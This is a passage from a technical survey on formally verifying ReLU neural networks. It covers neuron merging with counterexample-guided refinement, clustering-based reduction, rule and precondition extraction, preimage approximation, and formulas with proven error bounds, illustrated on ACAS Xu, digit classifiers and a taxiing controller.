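The idea of verifying a simplified network predates the ReLU tools. In 2010, Luca Pulina and Armando Tacchella worked with neurons that use the sigmoid, a smooth S-shaped function with values between 0 and 1. They enclosed the curve in a chain of rectangles. For example, the sigmoid rises from 0.5 to 0.73 between z = 0 and z = 1, so a single rectangle allows any value in that range. Two rectangles of half the width allow 0.5 to 0.62 on the left and 0.62 to 0.73 on the right. An existing solver, HySAT, then looked for a violation. If it found a spurious one, they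 made the rectangles narrower and tried again. According to the blog post *Thoughts on “An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks”*, the spurious counterexample only triggered this refinement, and a separate parameter determined how much to refine. The case study was a network with three hidden neurons that predicted the position of a robot's hand from the angles of its six joints. According to Elboher and colleagues, the method could handle at most a few dozen neurons. It also kept every neuron, so the simplified network was no smaller than the original.

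### Sorting the neurons

Elboher and colleagues shrink a network by merging two neurons from the same layer into one, which they can do any number of times. They assume that the network has a single output y and that the query has the form y > c. Most properties can be put in this form by adding the extra neurons described earlier. For every input, the merged network's output must be at least as high as the original's.

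Merging arbitrary pairs would not achieve this. Raising a hidden neuron's value may raise the output along one path and lower it along another, so there is no safe direction in which to round. Elboher and colleagues therefore first rewrite the network so that every hidden neuron has only one kind of effect:

1. They replace each hidden neuron with two copies that have the same incoming weights. One copy keeps the positive outgoing weights and the other keeps the negative ones.
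2. They work backwards from the output and split each copy again. One half keeps the connections to "increasing" neurons, meaning those whose rise raises the output, and the other half keeps the connections to "decreasing" neurons, whose rise lowers it.

Suppose a neuron has an outgoing weight of 2 to an increasing neuron, 4 to a decreasing neuron and −1 to another increasing neuron. It needs three copies, one for each connection, and no neuron needs more than four. The rewritten network computes exactly the same function, but an ACAS Xu network may grow from 300 hidden neurons to 1,200 before any neurons are merged.

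### The merging rule

Two neurons may merge if they are in the same hidden layer and the same class:

| Outgoing weights | Lead to | Effect of a rise on y | Merged incoming weight | Merged outgoing weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | increasing neurons | y rises | the larger of the two | the sum |
| Negative | decreasing neurons | y rises | the larger of the two | the sum |
| Positive | decreasing neurons | y falls | the smaller of the two | the sum |
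| Negative | increasing neurons | y falls | the smaller of the two | the sum |

When two increasing neurons are merged, the new neuron takes the larger of their weights on each incoming connection, so its value is at least as high as either original value. Its outgoing weights are the sums of the original outgoing weights, which has the same effect as keeping both neurons and raising each to this higher value. Since both neurons are increasing, the output cannot fall. Merging two decreasing neurons uses the smaller incoming weights instead, which lowers their value and so also keeps the output from falling. Merging until no pair can be merged leaves at most four neurons per hidden layer, however wide the original was.

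This argument relies on a larger weight giving a larger product, which is true only if the value it multiplies is not negative. ReLU outputs are never negative, so the rule is always safe from the second hidden layer onwards. In the first hidden layer, it is safe if the inputs are not negative.

### The example network on two boxes

In the example network, h1 and h2 both feed into y with a weight of 1, so they belong to the same class. Their weights from x1 are 1 and 1, and their weights from x2 are 1 and −1. The merged neuron takes the larger of each pair and an outgoing weight of 2, so the merged network computes

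2·ReLU(x1 + x2).

Let both inputs range from 0 to 1. The merged network reaches its maximum of 4 at (1, 1), where the true output is 2. We can therefore use it to prove that y never exceeds 4, with one neuron instead of two. If we try to prove that y never exceeds 3, the solver returns a counterexample such as (1, 1). The original network outputs only 2 there, so the counterexample is spurious. The only possible refinement is to undo the merge. The solver then proves the claim on the original network, so the merge has only added work.

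The same merge is unsound on the full box [−1,1]². At (1, −1) the merged network gives 2·ReLU(0) = 0, but the true output is 2. The rule raised h2's weight on x2 from −1 to 1, which lowers the product when x2 is negative. For x1 between 0.5 and 1 and x2 between −1 and −0.5, the merged network never exceeds 1, so a solver using it would falsely prove that y stays below 1.5 in that region.

Elboher and colleagues state their lemma for every input, although the caption of their worked example notes that its inputs are outputs of ReLUs and therefore not negative. Pixel brightnesses meet this condition, but the ACAS Xu angles run from −π to π, and the paper does not explain how the tool handles them. One remedy is to shift the inputs to u1 = x1 + 1 and u2 = x2 + 1, which both range from 0 to 2. The two hidden neurons then get biases of −2 and 0, and the merged neuron takes the larger bias, which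 gives 2·ReLU(u1 + u2). This is sound, but its maximum is 8, whereas simple interval arithmetic on the original network gives a bound of 4.

### Verify, test the counterexample, refine

The full procedure is a loop, known as counterexample-guided abstraction refinement:

1. Merge neurons to get a small network.
2. Run a verifier on it. If the answer is UNSAT, the property holds for the original network.
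3. If the answer is SAT, run the original network on the counterexample. If the original also violates the property, the counterexample is real and the loop ends.
4. Otherwise, split one or more merged neurons and return to step 2.

The loop ends if the verifier does, because enough splits restore the original network. If the verifier is sound and complete and every merge was valid, the whole procedure is also sound and complete. The order of the merges does not matter, since the weights depend only on which original neurons are grouped together. Each split therefore gives a network whose output lies between that of the original and that of the previous, coarser network.

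Elboher and colleagues tried two ways of choosing the first small network. One merges as many neurons as it can. The other picks some sample inputs, then repeatedly merges the pair of neurons with the most similar incoming weights until the property fails on a sample.

Step 4 uses the spurious counterexample to decide which neuron to split off. Each original neuron's score is the largest change in any of its incoming weights multiplied by the change in its value on the counterexample. In the worked example, three neurons have merged into one with incoming weights of 4 and −1, and the spurious counterexample is (1, 0), which gives the merged neuron a value of 4.

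| Neuron | Incoming weights | Value at (1, 0) | Largest weight change | Value change | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v1 | 1, −2 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| v2 | 4, −1 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| v3 | 2, −3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

The merge distorted v1 the most, so v1 becomes a separate neuron again, while v2 and v3 stay together.

CEGARETTE, a later extension described in *Tighter Abstract Queries in Neural Network Verification* (2022), also adjusts the threshold. If the merged network's output is always at least d above the original's, then proving that the merged network stays within a threshold of c + d proves that the original stays within c. When both inputs in the example range from 0.5 to 1, the merged network still reaches 4, but it always exceeds the original by at least 1, so y never exceeds 3 and the merge can stay. On [0,1]² this adjustment does not help, because both networks output 0 at (0,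 0), which makes d 0.

### Results on ACAS Xu

Elboher and colleagues combined their method with Marabou and compared it with Marabou alone, with a 20-hour limit per query. In a preliminary test, merging everything at the start was almost always faster than the more cautious alternative, so they used it for the first comparison, which tested two properties on all 45 ACAS Xu networks. The second comparison tested local robustness at 20 points per network, with δ = 0.1.

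| | Two properties | Local robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | 90 | 900 |
| Solved by Marabou alone | 35 | 893 |
| Solved with merging | 58 | 805 |
| Median time, Marabou alone | 63,671 s | 15.07 s |
| Median time, with merging | 1,045 s | 0.026 s |
| Average size of the final network | 385 neurons | 104 neurons |

The medians include only the queries that both versions solved. The original networks have 310 neurons, counting inputs and outputs.

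In the first test, merging clearly helped verification, even though the average final network was larger than the original. The initial splitting had added more neurons than the remaining merges removed. Elboher and colleagues suggest that the final network was still easier to verify because many of the original neurons remained merged.

The robustness result is mixed, because merging cut the median by 99% but also left 88 more queries unsolved. The robustness queries were comparatively easy, since Elboher and colleagues chose points where the best advisory was far ahead of the second best and asked only whether the second best could overtake it. With a gap that large, a very coarse network is often enough to settle the query. When it is not, the loop has to solve the query on a series of growing networks, and the last may be bigger than the original.

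### Freezing neurons instead of merging them

*Abstraction and Refinement* (Liu, Xing and colleagues, 2022) presents NARv, a tool that addresses both weaknesses. NARv sorts neurons only by whether they raise or lower the output, without separating positive and negative outgoing weights, so the network at most doubles in size. The neuron with weights of 2, 4 and −1 needs only two copies, because the connections with weights 4 and −1 both lower the output.

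NARv can also "freeze" a neuron, replacing it with a constant. An increasing neuron becomes its upper limit, a decreasing neuron becomes its lower limit, and the constant moves into the biases of the next layer. In the example on [0,1]², h2 never exceeds 1. Freezing it gives ReLU(x1 + x2) + 1, whose maximum is 3. This proves the claim that merging could not, and the reduced network again has one neuron. Freezing is also sound for negative inputs, because it uses limits on the neuron's value instead of comparing weights. NARv's merging rule still needs non-negative inputs, although Liu and colleagues, too, state it for every input. At each step, the tool applies the operation with the smallest estimated loss of accuracy, and it can reverse either one later.

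Liu and colleagues ran NARv and both versions of the earlier method on 900 ACAS Xu robustness queries for each value of δ, using Marabou as the verifier and a one-hour time limit. "Cautious" and "full" refer to the two ways of choosing the first network.

| δ | Solved: NARv | Cautious | Full | Hidden neurons left: NARv | Cautious | Full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 888 | 892 | 884 | 271 | 860 | 828 |
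| 0.02 | 881 | 815 | 731 | 210 | 882 | 824 |
| 0.03 | 893 | 497 | 368 | 212 | 887 | 784 |
| 0.04 | 886 | 327 | 233 | 229 | 884 | 684 |

At δ = 0.01, where all three methods solved nearly every query, NARv took 50 seconds on average and the other two took 629 and 1,373. The earlier method's final networks were two to three times as large as the originals. Its cautious version did better than its full version, whereas Elboher and colleagues had found the opposite, so the best amount of initial merging evidently depends on the queries.

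A second experiment used a digit classifier with 512 hidden neurons and a ten-hour time limit. It compared Marabou and Planet (Ehlers's tool), each with and without NARv, on 25 robustness queries per δ. The table gives average times, with the number of solved queries in brackets.

| δ | Marabou | NARv with Marabou | Planet | NARv with Planet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 60 s (25) | 100 s (25) | 366 s (25) | 119 s (25) |
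| 0.03 | 7,085 s (22) | 972 s (25) | 1,182 s (25) | 260 s (25) |
| 0.04 | 17,063 s (15) | 2,458 s (25) | 1,143 s (25) | 454 s (25) |
| 0.05 | 28,465 s (7) | 8,057 s (20) | 1,276 s (25) | 586 s (25) |

Reduction slowed Marabou on the easiest queries and sped it up on the others. It made Planet two to five times as fast throughout. At δ = 0.03 and above, the choice of verifier mattered about as much as reduction. At δ = 0.05, Planet alone solved more queries than Marabou with NARv, in less than a sixth of the time.

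### Grouping neurons that behave alike on data

The methods so far accept a loss of accuracy so that every merge is safe by construction. *DeepAbstract* (Ashok, Hashemi and colleagues, 2020) instead chooses merges that aim to preserve accuracy but are not safe by construction. It runs the network on sample inputs and records each neuron's outputs. It then uses k-means clustering, a standard method for grouping similar lists of numbers, to find neurons in the same layer that behave alike. It keeps one neuron from each group, with that neuron's own incoming weights and the sum of the group's outgoing weights.

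Ashok and colleagues found a lot of redundancy in wide networks. They tested digit classifiers with six hidden layers. If accuracy could fall by at most one percentage point, they could remove 6% of the neurons from networks with 50 per layer, 30% from those with 200 and 62% from those with 1,000.

The smaller network can be accurate without being an over-approximation. Suppose that all the samples for the example network have x2 = 0. Then h1 and h2 are equal on every sample, and h2 may represent both. The resulting network, 2·ReLU(x1 − x2), is exact on every sample, but at (1, 1) it gives 0 instead of 2.

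Ashok and colleagues transfer a proof to the original network by widening the limits on each layer to account for the distance between each neuron and its representative. They tested this on 200 images with a network of six layers of 300 neurons each. DeepPoly, a verifier based on linear bounds, proved robustness for 197 of the images on the original network in 48 minutes.

| Neurons removed | Proofs transferred | Time |
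|---|---|---|
| 13.3% | 195 | 36 min |
| 15.3% | 190 | 36 min |
| 18.1% | 63 | 35 min |
| 19.4% | 0 | 34 min |

In the last row, DeepPoly still proved robustness of the smaller network for 196 images, but the error term was so large that none of these proofs carried over to the original network. The approach could therefore remove 40% of this architecture's neurons with little loss of accuracy, but only about 15% before the number of proofs that carried over began to fall.

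Even the transferred proofs have a gap, because the method measures the distances only on the samples. Take the neurons ReLU(x) and ReLU(2x − 0.5), with x = 0.5 as the only sample. Both output 0.5, so the measured distance is zero. If x varies by up to 0.1 either way, the sum of their outputs ranges from 0.7 to 1.3, but twice the first neuron's output ranges only from 0.8 to 1.2, and the error term is zero, so it doesn't widen that range. The transfer is sound only if the distances hold throughout the neighbourhood, which samples cannot establish, although Ashok and colleagues call it sound.

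#### Linear combinations

*Syntactic vs Semantic Linear Abstraction and Refinement of Neural Networks* (Chau, Křetínský and Mohr, 2023) presents LiNNA, a tool that generalises clustering by replacing a neuron with a weighted sum of several others. It can therefore remove a neuron whose output is always twice another's, or the sum of two others', which clustering would miss. LiNNA keeps the neurons whose outputs vary most over the samples and finds the weights for the rest by least squares.

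In the example, a least-squares fit over [0,1]² gives h2 ≈ h1/7. The network becomes (8/7)·ReLU(x1 + x2), which is closer to the original on average than the earlier merge. But at (1, 0) it outputs 1.14 instead of 2, so it can't be used on its own to prove anything about the original.

In digit classifiers with at least 400 neurons per layer, LiNNA could remove 80% of the neurons without a significant loss of accuracy. A method that compares incoming weights instead of behaviour could remove 55%. LiNNA can also restore neurons when the smaller network misclassifies an input. Chau and colleagues found that removing too many neurons and then restoring some gave better accuracy than removing the right number directly. They did not run a verifier on any of the smaller networks.

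They prove an error bound of

b(1 − aᴸ⁻¹)/(1 − a),

where L is the number of layers, a depends mainly on the largest weights, and b also depends on how badly the weighted sums fit. When a is above 1, the bound grows exponentially with depth. If a is 3, for example, a network with eight layers has a bound of 1,093 times b. The theorem also covers only inputs on which the fit has been checked. Chau and colleagues describe the bound as not yet very practical, and report that the actual errors on unseen images were usually far smaller. That is good evidence that the smaller network is a faithful surrogate, but it cannot replace a proof.

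### Merging by output bounds

In *Fully Automatic Neural Network Reduction for Formal Verification*, Ladner and Althoff (2023) also look for neurons that behave alike, but they use proven bounds instead of samples. They use interval arithmetic to bound each neuron in the next layer over the input set of a particular query. If a group of neurons all stay within a small distance of some value, the method removes them and adds the interval of their possible contributions to the biases of the layer after that.

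Applied to h2 alone in the example, this gives

y = ReLU(x1 + x2) + [0, 1],

which means that y lies between 0 and 3 on [0,1]². The true output is always inside the interval, so the guarantee is built in, for any activation function that acts on one neuron at a time. It holds for the input set used in the construction and for every part of it. A verifier that splits the inputs can therefore reuse the same smaller network, but a different query generally needs a new one. Removing both neurons would reproduce plain interval arithmetic, so the method lets the user choose how much of the network to treat that crudely. It starts with a very small network and keeps more neurons until the proof succeeds or the original network is back.

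Because the bounds are specific to a query, the reductions can be large. For pixel changes of up to 0.01, the method kept 5% to 15% of the neurons in digit classifiers with up to six layers of 256 neurons, and still verified every image. For a convolutional classifier, it also merged neighbouring pixels of similar brightness, which left 28 of the 784 inputs on average and cut the time per image from 4.59 to 0.78 seconds. On one ACAS Xu property, where 61% of the neurons remained, the time fell from 7.38 to 4.21 seconds. Each comparison is with the same verifier, CORA, without reduction.

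Much of the gain for ReLU networks comes from removing neurons that output zero for every input in the set. This causes no error, and any tool that computes bounds can do it. The size of the reduced network is a poor measure of success. Ladner and Althoff report that a competing method can reduce an ACAS Xu network to ten neurons, but the output ranges then extend up to 10¹⁷, which makes them useless for checking any property.

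Merging also makes a proof harder for a third party to check, because someone must also show that the smaller network covers the larger one. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (Elboher, Isac and colleagues, 2025) outlines certificates for Ladner and Althoff's construction.

### When a smaller network is worth building

On [0,1]², where the true maximum of y is 2, each method reduces the example to one hidden neuron with the following results:

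| Method | Smaller network | Its highest output | Limit it proves for y | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging (Elboher and colleagues) | 2·ReLU(x1 + x2) | 4 | 4 | built in, for non-negative inputs |
| Freezing (Liu and colleagues) | ReLU(x1 + x2) + 1 | 3 | 3 | built in |
| Output bounds (Ladner and Althoff) | ReLU(x1 + x2) + [0, 1] | 3 | 3 | built in, for this box and its parts |
| DeepAbstract | 2·ReLU(x1 − x2) | 2 | 4 | needs an error bound |
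| LiNNA | (8/7)·ReLU(x1 + x2) | 2.29 | 3.14 | needs an error bound |

For the last two rows, the proved limit uses the largest error over the whole square. This error is easy to calculate here, but neither method computes it.

Linear bounds on the original network do better than all five. On this box h1 is always on and only h2 is unstable, so a single pass gives y ≤ 1.5x1 + 0.5x2 + 0.5, which is at most 2.5. Two neurons are too few to show any saving from reduction, but the comparison shows that linear bounds can give better results. A merged network discards information about how neurons depend on the inputs, while linear bounds keep much of it with little computation.

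Merging neurons made the most sense when verifiers relied on case splits and linear programs, whose running time rises steeply with the number of neurons. Elboher and colleagues' version still left 32 of 90 ACAS Xu queries unsolved after 20 hours each. The three bounding tools that solved every ACAS Xu query in the 2026 competition had less than two minutes for each. The queries are not identical and the hardware is newer, but the gap is too large for those differences to explain most of it. For a network of this size, there is now little reason to merge neurons before trying a bounding tool.

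Refining on counterexamples does not always help a bounding tool either. In *Counter-Example Guided Abstract Refinement for Verification of Neural Networks*, Demarchi and Guidotti (2022) kept all the neurons and used a spurious counterexample to choose which ReLUs a star-set tool should treat exactly instead of enclosing in triangles. On ACAS Xu networks, this worked no better than their existing way of choosing.

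Reduction looks more promising for wide image classifiers with small input changes, where many neurons barely vary and each removed neuron makes the sets smaller. On these networks, Ladner and Althoff made a bounding tool almost six times as fast, but on ACAS Xu it became less than twice as fast. CORA now offers their reduction and came sixth in the 2026 competition, although the ranking does not show how much the reduction contributed. None of the experiments described here tests a reduced network with α,β-CROWN or another of the fastest verifiers. Those tools already process many cases at once on graphics processors, so the speedup may not carry over to them.

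## Extracting rules, preconditions and simple formulas

A network with ten neurons is easier to verify than one with 300, but a person still cannot read it. Rules and short formulas can be simple enough for an engineer to compare with what the application requires, and a solver can check them against the network.

### Rules from weights and rules from queries

Researchers have been extracting rules from neural networks since 1988. El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado (2023), in *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks*, reviewed 89 papers containing 81 distinct methods, most of them suited to networks with few layers. They sort the methods mainly by technique, such as searching through possible rules or fitting a decision tree. They also keep the main grouping from earlier surveys, which depends on how much of the network's interior a method uses:

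- Pedagogical methods only query the network. They run it on many inputs and fit a readable model, often a decision tree, to its answers.
- Decompositional methods read the weights. They find rules for each neuron and then chain these into rules from inputs to outputs.
- Eclectic methods look at the interior but produce rules that link inputs directly to outputs.

Suppose a decompositional method is applied to a neuron with three inputs that are each 0 or 1, weights of 3, 2 and 2, and a bias of −3.5. No single input can turn the neuron on, but any two can, so the rule is "on if at least two of the three inputs are 1". The simplest algorithm finds such rules by testing every subset of inputs, up to 2ⁿ subsets for n inputs. Because a hidden ReLU neuron can output any non-negative number, decompositional methods usually round hidden values to a few levels, and the resulting rules describe the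 rounded network.

Pedagogical methods avoid this search, but their rules are surrogates, usually judged by fidelity. Suppose again that the example network's class is "high" when y > 0.5. The best rule with a single threshold on x1 is "high if x1 > 0, otherwise low", which agrees with the network on 89% of the box. It is wrong for some inputs, such as (0.1, 0), which gives y = 0.2. The rule "if x1 > 0.25, then high" makes no prediction for most of the box, but it is true without exception, and a solver can prove it.

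Even perfect fidelity on a sample proves nothing about the inputs outside it. Suppose someone adds three neurons to the example network, so that the output gains the term

−100,000 · [ReLU(x1 − 0.5) − 2·ReLU(x1 − 0.50005) + ReLU(x1 − 0.5001)].

This term is zero except where x1 lies between 0.5 and 0.5001, and it lowers y by 5 in the middle of that strip. The strip fills 1/20,000 of the box, so 1,000 random test points have a 95% chance of all missing it. If they do, the rule "if x1 > 0.25, then high" still passes the test, although it is now false.

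If the extracted rules agree with the network on all of 1,000 random inputs, we can be 95% confident that they disagree with it on less than about 0.3% of inputs drawn in the same way. This bound does not show where they disagree, and it does not apply to inputs from another source, such as an attacker.

A few of the older methods checked their rules against the network. El Mekkaoui and colleagues describe one of these, Thrun's Validity-Interval Analysis. It passes a rule's conditions through the network as intervals and uses linear programming to test whether they are consistent with the rule's conclusion. Today's verifiers use similar bounding methods.

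### Preconditions from activation patterns

Gopinath, Converse and colleagues (2019), in *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks*, combine the two aims by reading conditions off the network's own on/off decisions and proving them with Reluplex. The user chooses an output property, such as a particular class, and an input whose output has it. The algorithm then looks for a general condition that guarantees the same property:

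1. Run the network on the input and record its activation pattern.
2. Ask the solver whether every input with this pattern has the output property. If not, add the property to the pattern as a further inequality and stop. This is possible because the network is linear on the region.
3. Otherwise, remove the last hidden layer's neurons from the pattern, then those of the layer before, and so on, until the solver finds a counterexample. Put back the layer whose removal caused it.
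4. Within that layer, try removing the neurons one at a time, and leave out each one that the proof does not need.

The number of solver calls is at most the number of layers plus the number of neurons in the widest layer, which is 56 for an ACAS Xu network. The final pattern still fixes every neuron in the earlier layers, so it describes a convex set of inputs with flat sides.

In the example network, let the output property be y > 0 and the starting input (0.5, 0.25), where both neurons are on. Removing the whole layer from the activation pattern fails because (−1, 0) gives y = 0. Removing only neuron 1 works because h2 > 0 is enough to make y positive. Neuron 2 must then stay, since removing it too would remove the whole layer. The resulting rule is "if x1 > x2, then y > 0", which covers half the box, twice as much as the original region. Trying neuron 2 first would have given "if x1 +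 x2 > 0, then y > 0". The algorithm finds a minimal pattern, meaning that no other neuron can be removed, but this need not be the most general pattern. Each of these rules covers only half the box, while y is positive on three quarters of it.

If the output property is "high" instead, the algorithm stops at step 2, because y = 2x1 can be less than 0.5 when both neurons are on. It returns the original region with the extra condition 2x1 > 0.5.

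#### Conditions on a hidden layer

A condition that fixes every neuron up to some layer often covers very few inputs. Gopinath and colleagues therefore also look for conditions on a single hidden layer, which can cover many separate input regions. They run the network on a data set, record which neurons in the layer are on, and train a decision tree to predict the output class from these records. Each path through the tree is a candidate condition, such as "neurons 2 and 7 on, neuron 4 off". A solver can prove or refute each candidate in one call. If a candidate fails, they fix more neurons and try again, and they discard it if it fails even with the whole layer fixed.

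Input and hidden-layer conditions differed greatly in coverage on a digit classifier with ten layers of ten neurons. Gopinath and colleagues list 22 input conditions, nine of which covered ten or fewer of the 60,000 training images. Each of the eight hidden-layer conditions covered at least 3,075. Neither kind is easy to read for images, because an inequality over 784 pixels explains little. The researchers therefore find a box of images inside the region and display its darkest and lightest members.

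ACAS Xu has only five inputs, so its conditions are easier to interpret. The decision trees took four and a half minutes to produce candidates for one of the networks from 384,221 labelled inputs. One candidate for "clear of conflict" covered over 109,000 of the inputs, and Reluplex proved a strengthened version of it within five minutes. Gopinath and colleagues then broke the condition down into input regions and proved 3,600 of them at about a minute each, or 60 hours of solver time in total. These regions contained about 5,500 of the inputs.

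They also fitted a box inside each region. One box guarantees "clear of conflict" under these conditions:

- the distance to the intruder is 31,900 to 37,976 ft;
- the intruder's direction θ is 1.684 to 2.5133;
- the intruder's heading ψ is exactly −2.83;
- own speed is 414.3 to 506.86 ft/s;
- the intruder's speed is exactly 300 ft/s.

Experts on the system confirmed that such conditions were valid and new to them. But the box fixes ψ and the intruder's speed at exact values, so it has no volume, and a heading of −2.82 is already outside it. Of the 20 boxes in the paper's appendix, 18 fix at least one input in this way, because the method never extends a box beyond the smallest and largest values in the data. Another published box requires −0.314 ≤ θ ≤ −3.14. The two limits are presumably reversed, but as printed no angle satisfies them, so the statement is true of every network.

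#### Splitting a proof at a hidden layer

A hidden-layer condition can also divide a proof into two easier parts. To prove that every input in a set A leads to an output in a set B, one can prove that every input in A satisfies the condition and that the condition guarantees an output in B. Gopinath and colleagues tried this on three ACAS Xu properties, each of which requires the output "clear of conflict" throughout a region of inputs.

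| Property | Reluplex alone | With hidden-layer conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31 min | 7 min |
| 2 | no answer after 12 h | 1 h, then parallel jobs of up to 2 h 10 min |
| 3 | 5 h | 6 min, then parallel jobs of up to 1 h 30 min |

The seven minutes exclude the time to learn the conditions, but even with all four and a half minutes of learning added, the proof took less than half as long. The other two rows are harder to compare because they give the time for the longest of many parallel jobs instead of the total computing time. The condition also had to be made much less readable to be useful. For property 1, the proof fixed 48 of the 50 neurons in the layer.

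According to an erratum in the current version of the paper, the original publication defined these three properties incorrectly. Anyone repeating the experiment needs the corrected definitions, since the input box strongly affects Reluplex's running time. Today's faster bounding tools reduce the need to split such proofs by hand.

#### Stopping the network early

If a hidden-layer condition guarantees a class, a program can return that class as soon as the condition holds and skip the remaining layers. Gopinath and colleagues tested this form of distillation on a digit classifier with eight hidden layers. They used conditions on the third layer, which has 4,608 neurons, and kept the conditions that were right at least 98% of the time on 5,000 validation images. This cut the running time by 22% and lowered accuracy from 99.43% to 99.03%.

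The loss means 97 errors per 10,000 images instead of 57. With proved conditions there would be no loss, because the shortcut would always return the same class as the full network. Gopinath and colleagues did not attempt the proofs for this network because it was far larger than those Reluplex could handle.

### Enclosing the inputs that lead to an output

Inverse abstraction starts from a set of outputs and works back to the inputs that produce them, known as the preimage, whereas property inference generalises from one input. *Inverse Abstraction of Neural Networks Using Symbolic Interpolation* (Dathathri, Gao and Murray, 2019) approximates the preimage with two sets: an outer set that contains the whole preimage and possibly other inputs, and an inner set that contains only inputs from the preimage but may miss some.

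The algorithm works backwards through the network, one layer at a time. At each layer, it looks for an interpolant, a formula that holds for every value the layer maps into the target set and for no value produced by a sampled input whose final output is wrong. It builds the formula from as few linear inequalities as it can. A solver checks that the formula includes every value the layer maps into the target set, and the algorithm uses any counterexample to improve the formula. These checks make the enclosure sound, so the samples are needed only to keep it tight. The result becomes the target set for the layer before. To get an inner set, the algorithm encloses all the inputs that lead to other outputs and takes the remaining inputs.

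Dathathri and colleagues first tried this on a network with two hidden layers of ten neurons, trained to classify points by quadrant. For the third quadrant, the outer set had five convex pieces and the inner set had two. The two sets nearly coincided, and both showed that the network, though 99.65% accurate, misclassified some points near the quadrant's edge.

Their second network balances a pole on a cart by pushing left or right, based on the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and angular velocity. The outer set for "left" reduced to two linear inequalities joined by "or", and took under five minutes to compute. A controller that used this formula in place of the network still achieved a perfect score. Another application was a run-time monitor for a swimming robot with eight inputs. The monitor receives noisy readings and must raise an alarm if the true state could make the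 network output a large torque. Checking a reading against the outer set took 0.14 seconds on average and did not require analysing the network again.

The running time grew almost linearly with the number of layers, but exponentially with the number of neurons per layer. Part of the difficulty is unavoidable. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026) notes that computing a preimage exactly is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula.

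#### Newer methods

*Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (2025) obtains both sets from linear bounds on the output, like those in α,β-CROWN. The inner set contains the inputs whose lower bound is above the threshold, since their true output must be above it too. The outer set contains the inputs whose upper bound is above the threshold.

In the example network, the exact preimage of "high" is the set where x1 > 0.25 or x1 + |x2| > 0.5, which is 52% of the box. With both lower slopes at ½, the linear bounds are x1 ≤ y ≤ x1 + 2. The inner set is therefore x1 > 0.5, a quarter of the box. The outer set is the whole box, because x1 + 2 is above 0.5 everywhere. Splitting on both neurons makes the bounds exact in each case, so it gives the exact preimage in three pieces.

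A user may prefer fewer pieces to complete coverage. *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (2025) defines the task as finding convex pieces inside the preimage that cover at least a chosen share c of its volume. In the example, x1 > 0.5 covers 48% of the preimage, and the equally short rule x1 > 0.25 covers 73%. The paper describes sound methods as too slow for measuring a preimage's size, and only requires the answer to be right with probability at least 1 − δ. That may be enough to estimate how often something happens, but not to guarantee the output for a particular input, because there is a small chance that the pieces include inputs with the wrong output.

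*Enumeration-Guided Training* uses approximate preimages while training a safety certificate, a network whose output indicates which states of a system are safe. Enumeration finds whole regions where the certificate fails, with 95% coverage in the paper's toy example, while an ordinary attack finds only individual points. The training procedure can then correct the network throughout those regions.

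### Fitting a formula and proving its error

Turning a surrogate into a sound model takes three steps: fitting a simple formula to the network, choosing a margin, and using a verifier to check whether the network's output ever differs from the formula's by more than that margin.

The error of the least-squares fit to the example, y ≈ x1 + 2/3, is lopsided. The true output can be 2/3 below the fit but never more than 1/3 above it. The margin therefore gives the enclosure

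x1 ≤ y ≤ x1 + 1.

Two queries prove that x1 ≤ y ≤ x1 + 1, one searching for an input with y < x1 and the other for an input with y > x1 + 1. Both are UNSAT. Linear bounds alone prove that y ≥ x1. For the upper limit, they show only that y ≤ x1 + 2, so the verifier has to split on both neurons. In the four resulting cases, y − x1 equals x1, x2, −x2 or −x1, and none of these exceeds 1.

A proof depends on a formula's largest error, which least squares does not minimise, so least squares is not the best way to choose a formula for this purpose. For example, if the margin has to be the same on both sides, x1 + 2/3 needs a margin of 2/3, while x1 + 1/2 needs only 1/2.

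The enclosure is enough to settle some questions without using the network again. It shows that y never exceeds 2, which is the exact maximum, and that y can be above 1.5 only if x1 is above 0.5. It cannot be used to answer questions about x2, because the margin includes the whole effect of x2.

Dividing the inputs into cells and fitting a formula to each makes the margins smaller. On a 128 by 128 grid, the diagonal borders between the example's linear regions pass through only 256 of the 16,384 cells. In all the others, a linear formula fits exactly, so the margin is zero.

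#### The taxiing controller

ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak (2024), in *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time*, used a grid of this size for a network that steers an aircraft along a taxiway. The system comes from *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021), which modelled a Cessna taxiing at 5 m/s with a camera on its right wing. The controller estimates the aircraft's sideways position p and heading error θ from the image and sets the steering angle to

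φ = −0.74p − 0.44θ.

Nobody can write down the set of all images the camera might take, so a second network generates an image from p, θ and two other numbers that represent changes in the surroundings. The two networks joined together form a single ReLU network with four inputs. If the estimates were perfect, the steering angle would be exactly linear in p and θ, which probably helps explain why linear formulas work well here.

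For each cell, ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues fitted a formula by linear regression and used the largest and smallest errors they observed as the margin. They used α,β-CROWN and nnenum to check whether the network's output always lies within that margin of the formula. Neither tool produced an answer for about 80% of the cells, even when α,β-CROWN was given 12 hours. The researchers suspected this happened because the check compares the output with a formula in the inputs, which the tools could not accept directly. Where the tools did produce an answer, most of the margins were correct, but a few were too small by about 5% because sampling had missed the largest errors. The researchers then widened all the margins by 10%, but for most cells the margin remained an estimate.

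They turned some of the queries into the LinearizeNN benchmark, which appeared in *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024). The obstacle has since largely disappeared, at least for the selected queries. Ladner and colleagues report that in 2026 eight proof-producing tools, including nnenum, each settled all 60 queries, with 59 proofs and one counterexample. The competition's rules allow six hours for a whole benchmark, or an average of six minutes per query here. SuperSimple, which never splits, proved only 14 of the 59, so most of the margins are too tight for a single pass of linear bounds. SobolBox also gave 60 correct answers, but it relies on sampling, so its 59 "proofs" were only correct guesses.

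### Using an enclosure in a feedback loop

When a network controls a machine, engineers usually want to know which states the machine can reach, which requires following the network and the machine together over many steps. An enclosure makes this easier because it replaces the network with a linear formula and a bounded disturbance. Control engineers already have tools for such systems.

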